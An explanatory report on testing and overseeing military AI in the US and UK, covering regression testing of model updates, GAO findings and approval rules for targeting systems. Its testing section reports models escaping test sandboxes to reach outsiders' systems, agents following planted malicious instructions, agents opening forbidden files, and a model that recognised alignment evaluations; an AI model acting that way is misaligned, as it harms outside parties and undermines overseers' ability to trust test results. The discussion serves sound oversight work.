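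| Who reads the notes | Launchers reported, out of 100 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 88 | 5 hours |
| Summariser alone | 90 | 1 minute |
| Analysts checking the summariser's draft | 85 | 1 hour |
| Analysts reading first, then comparing with the draft | 96 | 5 hours |

In the third row, the analysts trust the draft, skim the notes and delete some correct entries that they cannot quickly confirm. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this. A commander with one hour might still choose the third arrangement over the analysts working alone, but should know about these problems.

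It is unclear whether the Defense Innovation Unit has chosen a supplier or whether anyone in DoD has used such a harness to approve a model.

### Retesting after an update

Suppose the Army runs its summariser on a platform like GenAI.mil, and the supplier offers a new version of the underlying model. It is unclear which tests DoD repeats in such a case. A sensible plan might look like this:

| Test | When to repeat it | Why |
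|---|---|---|
| Scan of the model file and software | Always | The supplier has delivered new files |
| Summaries of old notes with known launchers | Always | Retraining can change any result |
| Attacks | Always, with some new ones | The supplier may have trained the model to resist the old ones |
| Trial with analysts | For major versions, or when the summaries look different | People may trust a more fluent draft too much |
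| Failing networks | When the surrounding software or the model's tools change | The result depends mostly on the system around the model |

In the second row, the testers have 200 old sets of notes, each mentioning one launcher. The current version's summaries include 180 of the launchers (90%), and the new version's include 172 (86%). The testers have to work out whether this drop of four percentage points could be luck before anyone rejects the new version.

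Because both versions read the same notes, the testers can look at the notes on which the versions differ. Suppose there are 16, and only the old version mentioned the launcher in 12 of them, while only the new one did in the other four. If the versions were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would turn up about 8% of the time. This result is a reason to suspect that the new version is worse, but it doesn't prove it.

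With 2,000 sets of notes and the same proportions, the split would be 120 to 40. A split that uneven would almost never happen by chance, so the testers could be confident that the new version was worse.

The burden of proof matters just as much. If DoD rejects a new version only when testers prove it is worse, small tests will let almost everything through. With 200 notes, the margin of error on the difference between the two versions is about four points either way, so even a tie would not have ruled out a real drop of three points. It would be safer to set the largest acceptable drop in advance, say three points, and require enough notes to rule out anything bigger. In this example, 2,000 notes would be enough, with a margin of about 1.2 points.

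Adding notes to the test is more useful than repeating it on the same notes. Ten runs on 20 notes reveal less than one run on 200, because a model that misreads an unusual note may misread it every time. Some repetition still helps, because a model can give different answers on different runs.

Measuring rare failures takes even more tests. If the new version resists all 300 independent attacks of the same kind, testers can say with 95% confidence only that such attacks succeed less than about 1% of the time. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they need about 3,000 attacks without a failure. On a platform that handled a million hostile documents, even a 0.1% success rate would mean 1,000 successful attacks. Real attackers also learn from each attempt, so the true rate could be higher.

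Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If the testers run 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good version has about a 64% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A team under a deadline will soon learn to dismiss failures. When a failure is surprising, it is better to repeat that test with new material while users keep the old version.

Agents are even harder to test, because an update can change how every agent built on the model behaves, and the tester has to know what the right answers are for each one. Writing a small test for each of 100,000 agents, at half an hour each, would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 24 people. DoD would have to limit its own testing to the agents that many people use or that can do the most damage, and ask the builders of the other agents to check those.

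In the example, the testers should hold back the new version and find more notes. It is less clear who can enforce that decision. The authorizing official is not responsible for performance, and the President's memorandum, NSPM-11, requires government approval for material changes but does not specify who gives it. The CDAO's office runs GenAI.mil and could presumably postpone an update, but if it set a three-point limit, the Barrier Removal Board could waive it.

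A staged release would make the decision easier. The platform could first offer the new version to 1% of its users, about 20,000 people, and keep the old one running for everyone else. The contract would have to require the supplier to keep the old version available, because many companies retire old models when they release new ones.

### Who should run the tests

The supplier has the model months before anyone else, knows how it was trained, and can run more tests than DoD ever will. But it wants to sell the model, and it may never have seen a military supply report.

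The *buying office*, which is the CDAO's in the case of GenAI.mil, knows what users do with the platform and controls what reaches them. It can test a model with DoD's own data and tools, but its weakness is that it is under pressure to deliver.

The *operational test office*, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports on whether weapons work. Congress created it in 1983 to be independent of the people who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. He argued in a memorandum that the office had redundant functions that no law required, and his department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

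The office's 46 staff also have to oversee DoD's major weapons, so they can hardly test every update to a chatbot. The office's AI manual also excludes generative AI, so it would first have to write new methods. It could still check samples of the CDAO's work.

The *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (CAISI) is a civilian body within NIST. Some leading companies have given it access to models before release under voluntary agreements, the first dating from 2024. It can also compare suppliers. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. However, it has no power to stop a release on GenAI.mil, and it has less expertise in military tasks than DoD.

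| Tester | Can start before public release | Knows the military task | Has no stake in a quick release | Can stop a release on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Yes | Rarely | No | Yes, by withholding the model |
| CDAO's office | If the supplier agrees | Yes | No | Probably |
| Operational test office | If the supplier agrees | Yes | Yes | No, but it can report a failure |
| CAISI | Under voluntary agreements | Partly | Mostly | No |

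None of the four can do the whole job in 30 days, but they could share it. CAISI could attack the model before its release, while the supplier can still fix it. The CDAO's office could spend the 30 days testing the model on DoD's own tasks and data, using the supplier's results to decide what to test most closely. The operational test office could then repeat a few of the tests without telling the others which ones. This would work only if the testers shared results as quickly as new models arrive, but some of the military results would be classified.

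### Tests that escape and tests that models recognise

Testing can itself do harm. In 2026 several leading AI companies disclosed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had reached real systems belonging to outsiders. In some cases testers had told the model it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

An evaluation harness that runs attacks and connects to secret and top secret work could cause a worse accident. Telling a model that its surroundings are simulated does not isolate it. Someone who did not set up the test should confirm that the test network has no way out, and someone should watch the traffic during the test and be able to cut the connection. The National Security Agency's search for ways a model could escape from GenAI.mil is therefore as relevant to the test network as to the finished service.

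A model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of one frontier model almost always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The finding makes good behaviour in these tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in service, although it does not prove that the model behaved better because it considered this possibility.

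The problem is greatest for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent opens files it has no permission to read. A failure in such a test is still informative, since the model misbehaved even though it may have detected that it was being tested. The problem is smaller when testing whether a summariser mentions a launcher, because there is little reason to expect it to read old notes more carefully than new ones.

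More realistic tests would help, and DoD could build them from tasks its staff have done. But the most realistic test of an agent connects it to real mail, files and networks, and those connections can let the test reach outsiders. DoD can partly avoid this conflict by continuing to measure the agent's behaviour after release. Suppose an agent tries to open forbidden files in one of every 1,000 test tasks but in five of every 1,000 real ones. The access controls should block it in both cases, and the difference would be a sign that the test was too easy to recognise or too unlike the agent's real work.

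## What auditors found in ten Pentagon AI projects

Someone must monitor an agent in service to compare its behavior there with its behavior in tests. In the summer of 2025, GAO, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The survey was part of a review, published on 14 October 2026, of how DoD applies its own principles for responsible AI.

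### The principles and tenets

DoD adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed them in a memorandum from the Deputy Secretary:

- *responsible*: people exercise judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use;
- *equitable*: DoD takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias;
- *traceable*: the relevant staff understand how the AI works and how its developers built it;
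- *reliable*: the AI has well-defined uses, and DoD tests it for those uses throughout its life;
- *governable*: DoD can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

The memorandum also set out six "foundational tenets" for putting the principles into practice. The last column shows how each one applies to the Army's image sorter.

| Tenet | What DoD should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
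| Governance | Set up oversight and clear policies, in each component and across DoD | The Army names a body to oversee the sorter |
| Warfighter trust | Train users, and test systems with real-time monitoring and user feedback | Somebody tracks the sorter's recall in service |
| Product and acquisition life cycle | Manage risk from development through purchase to use | The contract gives testers access to the training data |
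| Requirements validation | Build responsible AI into the requirements for AI systems | The requirements set a minimum recall in snow |
| Ecosystem | Work with industry, universities and allies | The Army compares errors with an ally that has a similar model |
| Workforce | Recruit, train and keep people with the right skills | The programme office has someone who can interpret test scores |

Under the memorandum, DoD "will implement" responsible AI in accordance with these tenets. But in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out that "it's not a department instruction" and described the tenets as something DoD has signalled that its staff should implement. Most of the tenets are also duties of the whole department, so it is hard to tell whether a single project has broken one.

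The January 2026 strategy, which puts speed first, has since changed the definition of "responsible" AI. According to GAO, responsible AI must now use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. None of the five principles concerns suppliers' usage policies. The strategy also requires the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy's directives, but it is unclear whether the CDAO has revised the tenets.

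### What the officials answered

GAO asked ten parts of DoD about one use of AI each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the five armed services in the department, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which also gives most of these results:

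| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements | Four reported that theirs were not aligned with the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

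Identifying risks is part of a team's job, since any model that recognises targets will sometimes be wrong. The four teams that had found no risks may therefore be more worrying than those that had, unless they had barely started. Czyz told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that some of the projects were at an early stage.

An early stage is a weaker excuse for the four projects with unaligned requirements, because requirements come near the start of a project and shape both the contract and the tests. If the sorter's requirements cover only how many pictures it must process in an hour, a supplier can meet them with a model that misses half the launchers, and the Army may have to pay for a contract change to get anything better. However, an experimental prototype may reasonably have no formal requirements yet. The press accounts also differ on how bad this result is. KJZZ reports that the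 requirements were not "aligned" with the tenets, which could mean a partial mismatch, while EconoTimes reports that no requirements matched them.

The three officials who did not know about monitoring may have worked on projects that had not decided on it yet. The question was about the system's outputs, so an official could be sure that cybersecurity staff would look for intruders and not know who would check for missed launchers. But a project cannot leave this decision until the end. If a drone keeps no record of its sorter's choices, nobody can check them, and adding that record later could mean changing the hardware.

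The answers on oversight are better, though they describe what components had put, or begun to put, in guidance. At least two components had taken steps towards an oversight body but none towards oversight activities.

### How far ten answers go

GAO looked at fewer than 3% of DoD's 378 reported uses of AI, and CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher. GAO cautions that the results do not show how common these problems are across DoD.

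GAO's sample was not random, because it took one project from each of ten selected components, so the Army's answer is weak evidence about the Army's other projects. Even a random sample of ten would be too small for a precise estimate. If three of the ten had no known monitoring plan, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. Officials were also describing their own work, so some may have described it too favorably, and others may not have known about plans that existed.

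The officials answered before Hegseth's strategy made speed the priority, so practice may have worsened since then. It may also have improved, because early projects have had more than a year to write their monitoring plans.

But a small sample can disprove a claim about every project. If DoD reliably made sure that each project planned its monitoring, GAO would have been unlikely to find three officials in ten who did not know of a plan.

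Some answers also identified causes, which can be useful even if few people report them. Bot Mutiny reports the Marine Corps as saying that tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment. This could affect any Marine project that handles secrets. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. Training Air Force staff would not solve that, but better contract terms might.

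### Guidance from the centre, work in the components

The CDAO gives guidance on responsible AI and the components carry it out, under a plan called the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* that assigns 64 lines of effort to particular offices. The 2021 memorandum called for the final plan by 23 October 2021, but DoD issued it in June 2022, about eight months late. Military Times reports that, according to CDAO records, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026.

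According to GAO, the plan requires components to find their own staff and money for the work. A component with no AI specialists therefore needs more help from the CDAO, which can offer little. In February 2026, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts, so each person would have had 126 of the known uses to look after.

DoD authorized the ten posts in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while CDAO was restructuring after its move under the research and engineering office.

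The Responsible AI Working Council was meant to connect the centre with the components. According to EconoTimes, GAO linked the long gap in its meetings to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on risk management. Both were worthwhile, which suggests that the division was too small to write new guidance while helping people use existing guidance.

Bot Mutiny reports that the gap made it hard for Joint Staff officials to coordinate work under the 2022 plan. Air Force officials, while building their own governance structure, also found it hard to learn what other components were doing. The Air Force may therefore have spent time solving problems that the Army had already solved.

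Part of the problem may be how DoD set up the council. The Department of Defense memorandum gave it specific jobs with deadlines in 2021, such as writing the plan and advising on purchases. It left the council's later role to be defined in the plan, and five years later the council still had no charter.

The council's membership is worth keeping, however. The memorandum gives seats to DoD's general counsel, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and the policy under secretary's office. None of the three has to be included in the team Congress ordered to write standards for assessing models. Council members need only be colonels, Navy captains or civilians of similar rank, so they can share advice but would struggle to settle a dispute between two under secretaries.

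### Recommendations, new and old

In October, GAO recommended that DoD's CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. DoD agreed to both recommendations by email. According to KJZZ, it had not carried out either by 22 October and did not respond when NPR asked when it would.

Eight days was very little time, but DoD's agreement alone is weak evidence that it will act. The CDAO's office could write a charter quickly, although getting the components to accept it would take longer. The staffing recommendation is harder to reconcile with what CDAO officials told GAO about leaving posts empty. DoD could still meet it by borrowing specialists from the services or moving some of the division's work elsewhere.

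GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering DoD to carry out earlier recommendations. One dates from March 2022, when GAO asked DoD to define who does what when its organisations work together on AI. DoD agreed, and has since carried out the other six recommendations from that review. To carry out this one, officials expected to publish a charter for the CDAO and then a directive on the components' roles. The charter appeared in November 2024, but DoD had to update it because of the August 2025 reorganisation. Officials now expect to finish by April 2027.

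The other earlier recommendations concern staff. In December 2023 GAO found that DoD could not fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that require AI skills. GAO asked the CDAO to assign responsibility for fixing this and to set a timeline. DoD planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and finish the remaining steps by March 2027, but GAO had received no further information by September 2025. Until DoD knows which posts require AI skills, it cannot reliably judge whether ten people in the Responsible AI Division are too few or whether the Air Force has specialists to lend.

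### Lessons that nobody has to write down

The same habit of working alone affects how DoD buys AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at DoD. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from their purchases, because their policies did not require it. Thirteen purchases are too few to represent the whole government, but this finding depends less on the sample because GAO confirmed it by reading the agencies' policies.

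One of the four DoD purchases was Maven, which resembles the sorter because it analyses images to identify possible targets for people to assess. DoD first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliverables because the contracts contained no clear requirements. They are now adding measures of model performance before they award the next contracts. The four surveyed projects whose requirements did not match the tenets could learn from this experience, but no policy required Maven's staff to record it.

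Programme offices could also usefully share information about prices. GAO reports that the proposed licence fees for an AI system that helps the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle find targets were around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused the offer. Another programme office facing a similar one would negotiate better if it knew about the proposed fees and the Army's refusal.

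Under the 2022 plan, the CDAO was supposed to produce a toolkit for buyers, with standard contract clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights. The toolkit was still under development in September 2025. GAO recommended that DoD require its officials to collect lessons, including good contract clauses, and submit them to a repository that other agencies can use. DoD agreed, but GAO lists the recommendation as open.

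### Does central review slow useful tools?

Hegseth objects that oversight takes time the armed forces do not have. In a January speech he complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", KJZZ reports. If a soldier waits a year for a good sorter, launchers that it would have found during that year may go unnoticed.

Some evidence supports him. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed about buying AI, including DoD, thought traditional purchasing was too slow for the technology. Staff on the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared infrastructure for AI, said that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not suit AI. MeriTalk's *The Pentagon's Push From Lab to Operational AI* reports a trade-press survey in which 43% of DoD's IT leaders named governance and compliance blockers as a top reason that projects stall. But 44% named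 insufficient cybersecurity planning, and only 27% of the organisations had an approved AI governance framework. Unclear rules may therefore have hindered some of the stalled projects as much as strict ones did.

In GAO's October review, officials from six of the ten components thought that sharing resources and good practices would make it easier to apply the tenets, Military Times reports, and officials also wanted more access to people who know the guidelines. These answers suggest that a larger central office could save projects time if it supplied what they lack, such as tools that work on classified networks. They do not refute Hegseth, because GAO asked what would help officials apply the tenets, and few people would answer that question by asking for less review.

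A shortage of experts can cause delay. Homeland Security officials told GAO that limited access to data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed their purchasing work. At the Pentagon, the Responsible AI Division had three people and its council had stopped meeting for months, so it is hard to blame the division for much of the department's slowness.

The objection would be much stronger if DoD made the division approve every project. Suppose each review took one person two weeks. Three reviewers would then need 252 weeks, or almost five years, to review 378 uses, and companies would have replaced most of the models before they were reviewed. Even with all ten posts filled, the reviews would take nearly a year and a half. The same ten people could write a standard monitoring plan and contract clauses in a few months, and every project could start using them at once.

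## Named approvers for high-risk military AI

A defence ministry that cannot review every AI project centrally can send the riskiest ones to senior officials. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) rates AI projects by risk and links each rating to a level of approval. DoD has a comparable scheme only for weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, three top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops use them.

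### Britain's risk ratings

The British rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Version 1.1, from November 2024, appears to be current. The MOD planned to review the rules at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place.

JSP 936 covers weapons as well as software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures, helps plan operations or does personnel work, so a British version of the image sorter would need approval. It excludes common office tools when their output poses little risk.

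Every project must have an ethical risk assessment at the start and after any material change. The assessment covers reliability and security because the MOD's ethical principles include them. It combines the likelihood and impact of the risks into one of five ratings.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the MOD's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
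| Major | A body that oversees the whole department, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

The published rules give no figures that separate a major risk from a severe one. Part 2 contains more detailed guidance, but *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence AI teams, lists it as unavailable to the general public. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether a project has the right rating.

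The rating is based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. Suppose a tool that recommends targets would be a severe risk by itself. The team adds a rule that an officer must check every recommendation, and lowers the rating to moderate. The project then never reaches the Second Permanent Under Secretary, who might have doubted that busy officers would really check. Rating projects without their safeguards would create the opposite problem, because nearly every project connected with weapons would go to the most senior approvers. A sensible compromise would be for someone outside the team to confirm any rating that depends heavily on a safeguard.

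The MOD's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets AI policy, could do this. JSP 936 singles out AI used in physical attacks, and novel or contentious uses, for special attention, but leaves some doubt about whether all such projects must go to the unit or only those with a high enough rating.

### Senior officers who do not approve models

Each of the MOD's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025, 17 had done so, including the Army and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, according to the MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Minutes from the MOD (2024) show that in May 2024 the organisations were nominating an "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer", apparently an earlier name for the same role.

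The present title describes the role better. The senior officers make sure that their organisations have suitable rules, training and ways to escalate serious risks. They are not responsible for building systems, assuring that they work or deploying them, and the job does not require them to approve models.

The exception is when a system moves between organisations, such as from a research laboratory to the Army. The Army's senior officer must then "understand and accept the risk of using the product". This is a heavy demand because the officer's job does not include assuring individual systems, so they will depend on the quality of other people's evidence.

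The executive board of each organisation must also send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check. A yearly statement can show that an organisation has too few testers, but it can come months too late to stop a bad model from going into service.

### Records and duties after deployment

JSP 936 requires MOD staff to keep or provide several kinds of evidence:

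- the reasons for decisions about ethical risk;
- who is responsible and accountable for each use, and how people control the system;
- the origin of the data used in training and testing;
- each model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses;
- the conditions in which tests have shown acceptable performance.

For projects with major or higher risks, the MOD also recommends recording why AI is a better choice than existing technology. That record could be useful after a failure because it shows what the approver knew about the alternatives.

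JSP 936 requires staff to monitor a system's performance and surroundings once it is in service. After an update, they must test old abilities as well as new ones, which should catch a sorter that now works in snow but no longer works in the desert. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until officials at the right level have reviewed it. DoD's tailoring guide has no equivalent rule for poor performance. JSP 936 does not, however, set an error rate at which staff must act or name the person who must switch the system off.

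The MOD also softened these duties in a cover note, which calls the rules in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state". Under the note, a team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

### How the British scheme works in practice

Most of the available evidence comes from the MOD itself. *Laying the Groundwork* summarises statements from the senior officers and describes the work as being at a formative stage. Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Every statement identified a need for more suitably qualified and experienced people, which the MOD called the most significant challenge.

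The MOD concluded that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. This is weak evidence, because the organisations were describing themselves. The report also omits how many projects received each rating and how many an approver refused or sent back. Those figures would help Parliament judge whether the ratings change anything.

According to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), a freedom of information request showed that the MOD keeps no central record of this use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. JSP 936 requires a clear label on products made with AI, though the rule may not cover low-risk office tools. Staff could label every document even without a central record, but without that record the MOD cannot easily find out how often they leave the label off.

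*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical challenges of applying JSP 936 by reviewing its requirements, so it is better evidence about the rules than about how staff follow them. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and for transparency about how Britain deploys military AI. JSP 936 already requires testing, so transparency is the larger gap, and it is unclear whether any outside auditor has checked the yearly statements.

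Approvers are also under pressure to move quickly. In June 2026 the Defence Secretary and other leaders wrote to all defence personnel about the importance of adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries (*Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026).

### Which American weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense directive of January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

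Autonomous weapons need senior approval unless an exemption applies. The officials must verify the following main points, among others.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |
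| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | The system, its training and its procedures have demonstrated this |
| Failures | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Safety and security measures are in place, and so is monitoring |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, and have shown that staff can quickly reprogram the system |
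| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, the officials must also verify that the weapon is designed to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or get more instructions from the operator.

Under the monitoring requirement, an autonomous weapon should not pass the review for fielding if its team does not know whether anyone will monitor it. Three of the ten teams in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

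The directive calls for testing to a standard that fits the possible consequences of a mistake, but it sets no maximum error rate, so the approvers have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. This is still an improvement on the image sorter, where no official clearly accepts the risk of missed launchers.

A working group helps the approvers and includes representatives of DoD's lawyers, the operational test office and the CDAO. This gives it legal and testing expertise that Congress did not require on the team that sets standards for assessing models.

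The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does one or the other. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explained this before the 2023 edition. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". British policy promises "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners prefer, but qualifies it by referring to "context-appropriate" human involvement. Both standards leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them.

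### Exemptions

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only objects as targets;
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels under the same two conditions;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some jammers.

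The exemption for defending bases is easy to justify, because an operator facing 30 incoming missiles may not have time to select each one, and the missiles have nobody on board. These weapons can go through DoD's ordinary approval process without the three senior officials, but they still need testing, legal review and a design that allows for human judgment.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. An autonomous program that attacks an enemy's power station through a network therefore needs no approval under the directive, though other rules may apply.

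Approval can also cover later versions of a weapon. A new review is needed only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval. If a supplier retrains a model every month, somebody must judge each time whether the change is substantial. The working group can advise on this only if the organisation that owns the weapon asks.

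### Waivers and the missing update

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior reviewers can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for a waiver. Under a waiver, the duties to test the weapon, review its legality and allow for human judgment still apply, but three officials no longer have to confirm that others have carried them out.

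In the FY2026 NDAA, Congress required the Secretary to notify its defence committees of waivers. The committees can then ask why a need was urgent and whether it still is. The notices would not cover a weapon that avoided the review because DoD classed it as semi-autonomous, since that requires no waiver.

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could also claim the power to waive the review, because the review comes from a directive rather than a statute. The directive, however, gives that decision to the Deputy Secretary. It is unclear whether DoD would report a waiver by the board to Congress.

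NSPM-11 required the directive to be updated by 3 September 2026 and reviewed every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. It is unclear whether DoD has since issued the update, and therefore whether the rules on approval, exemptions or waivers have changed. A missed deadline would leave the 2023 edition in force.

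### A model that ranks targets

The two schemes differ most clearly for software that helps people choose targets. Suppose a headquarters has a list of 60 possible missile launchers. A model ranks them by the danger they pose, an operator selects which to attack, and an artillery unit fires.

Both countries are developing tools of this kind. In January 2026 the MOD named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for a targeting programme called Asgard, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. POST, Parliament's research office for science, describes a planned "digital targeting web" in which human "deciders" confirm threats. In June the Pentagon announced tools that would scan intelligence and give commanders options but not select or strike targets themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader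 role for AI in setting military targets*.

| | Britain, under JSP 936 | United States, under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover the ranking model? | Yes, as a decision-support tool | Only if it is part of a weapon system |
| Who approves it? | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a department-wide body or the Army, depending on the rating | Officials in the ordinary approval process; no senior review |
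| Who accepts it from the developers? | The receiving organisation's senior officer for AI, if it comes from another organisation | The directive names nobody |
| Who selects each target? | The operator | The operator |

In Britain, the Second Permanent Under Secretary must approve the model if the team rates the residual risk as severe. If the team can justify a moderate rating, an official inside the Army may approve the model instead.

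In the United States, the senior weapons review does not apply. If the model is separate software and DoD does not count it as a weapon system, none of the directive applies. If it is part of a weapon system, the weapon is semi-autonomous, because the directive's definition of that term expressly allows software to present potential targets to operators and prioritise those they have selected. The rules on testing and human judgment would then apply, but the three senior officials would not have to sign. The host system's ATO would not establish whether the model ranks targets well.

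CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that DoD should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's testing rules would then apply to the ranking model. But this change would not by itself require the senior officials' approval, because the weapon would still be semi-autonomous if an operator selected the targets.

That condition can become a formality. If the operator has ten minutes for all 60 launchers, each gets ten seconds. The operator still formally selects every target, but may do little more than accept the model's order. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that current human oversight cannot survive targeting at machine speed, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgments must remain human. DoD could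 start by testing how often operators reject a bad recommendation when they have ten seconds to decide.

The position changes if the operator approves a whole class of target, such as every launcher of a certain model that a drone finds that night. The directive does not count a general type of target as a "specific target group". If the drone then finds and attacks launchers without further approval, it is an autonomous weapon. DoD would need approval from three officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Two officials must approve at both stages, so four are involved in total.

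In Britain, the same change would require a new risk assessment and probably a higher rating. It would also test the MOD's policy on human involvement. In June, officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The defence minister, Luke Pollard, later told Parliament that people must be involved when weapons detect, select and engage targets (UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*).

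### Whether a named approver helps

The main reason to name an approver is that people read a document more carefully when they will have to answer for it. For example, an approver who had to accept the combined remaining risk of the sorter and the summariser would have good reason to ask how many launchers the two miss between them. Naming an approver also lets worried testers know whom to warn and Parliament or Congress know whom to question.

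Naming approvers has less effect as their number grows. Under the American directive, all three officials must verify the same list, so each may assume that another has studied the test results. The officials could avoid this by agreeing who will take the lead on checking each item. Britain has a similar problem with major risks, which may go to a committee.

A more serious objection is that senior officials may approve systems they cannot assess. The Second Permanent Under Secretary is unlikely to know whether a ranking model's test data were realistic, and the shortage of qualified staff in the MOD makes good advice harder to get. If the official relies entirely on the project team, their signature records who approved the system without adding any scrutiny.

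An approver can reasonably approve a model without understanding its weights, just as a minister can approve a bridge without calculating the load on each beam. JSP 936 accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual output, and relies on testing to show the overall risk. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising the evidence around explicit claims. One claim might be that the model puts at least nine of the ten most dangerous launchers in its top 15, even in snow. The approver can then ask who tested this, on how many cases, and what happened in the worst one.

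A team can choose claims that its model is sure to meet, so an independent tester should choose some of them and tell the approver directly about any disagreement. If the approver goes ahead anyway, the file should record why.

The other common objection is delay. One official who had to approve all 378 of DoD's reported uses of AI in a year would face about three every two working days. If only 5% needed that official's approval, the official would review 19, or roughly one every three weeks. Grading uses by risk therefore answers most of the objection, and deputies can cover absences. The American review could still become busier, because Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

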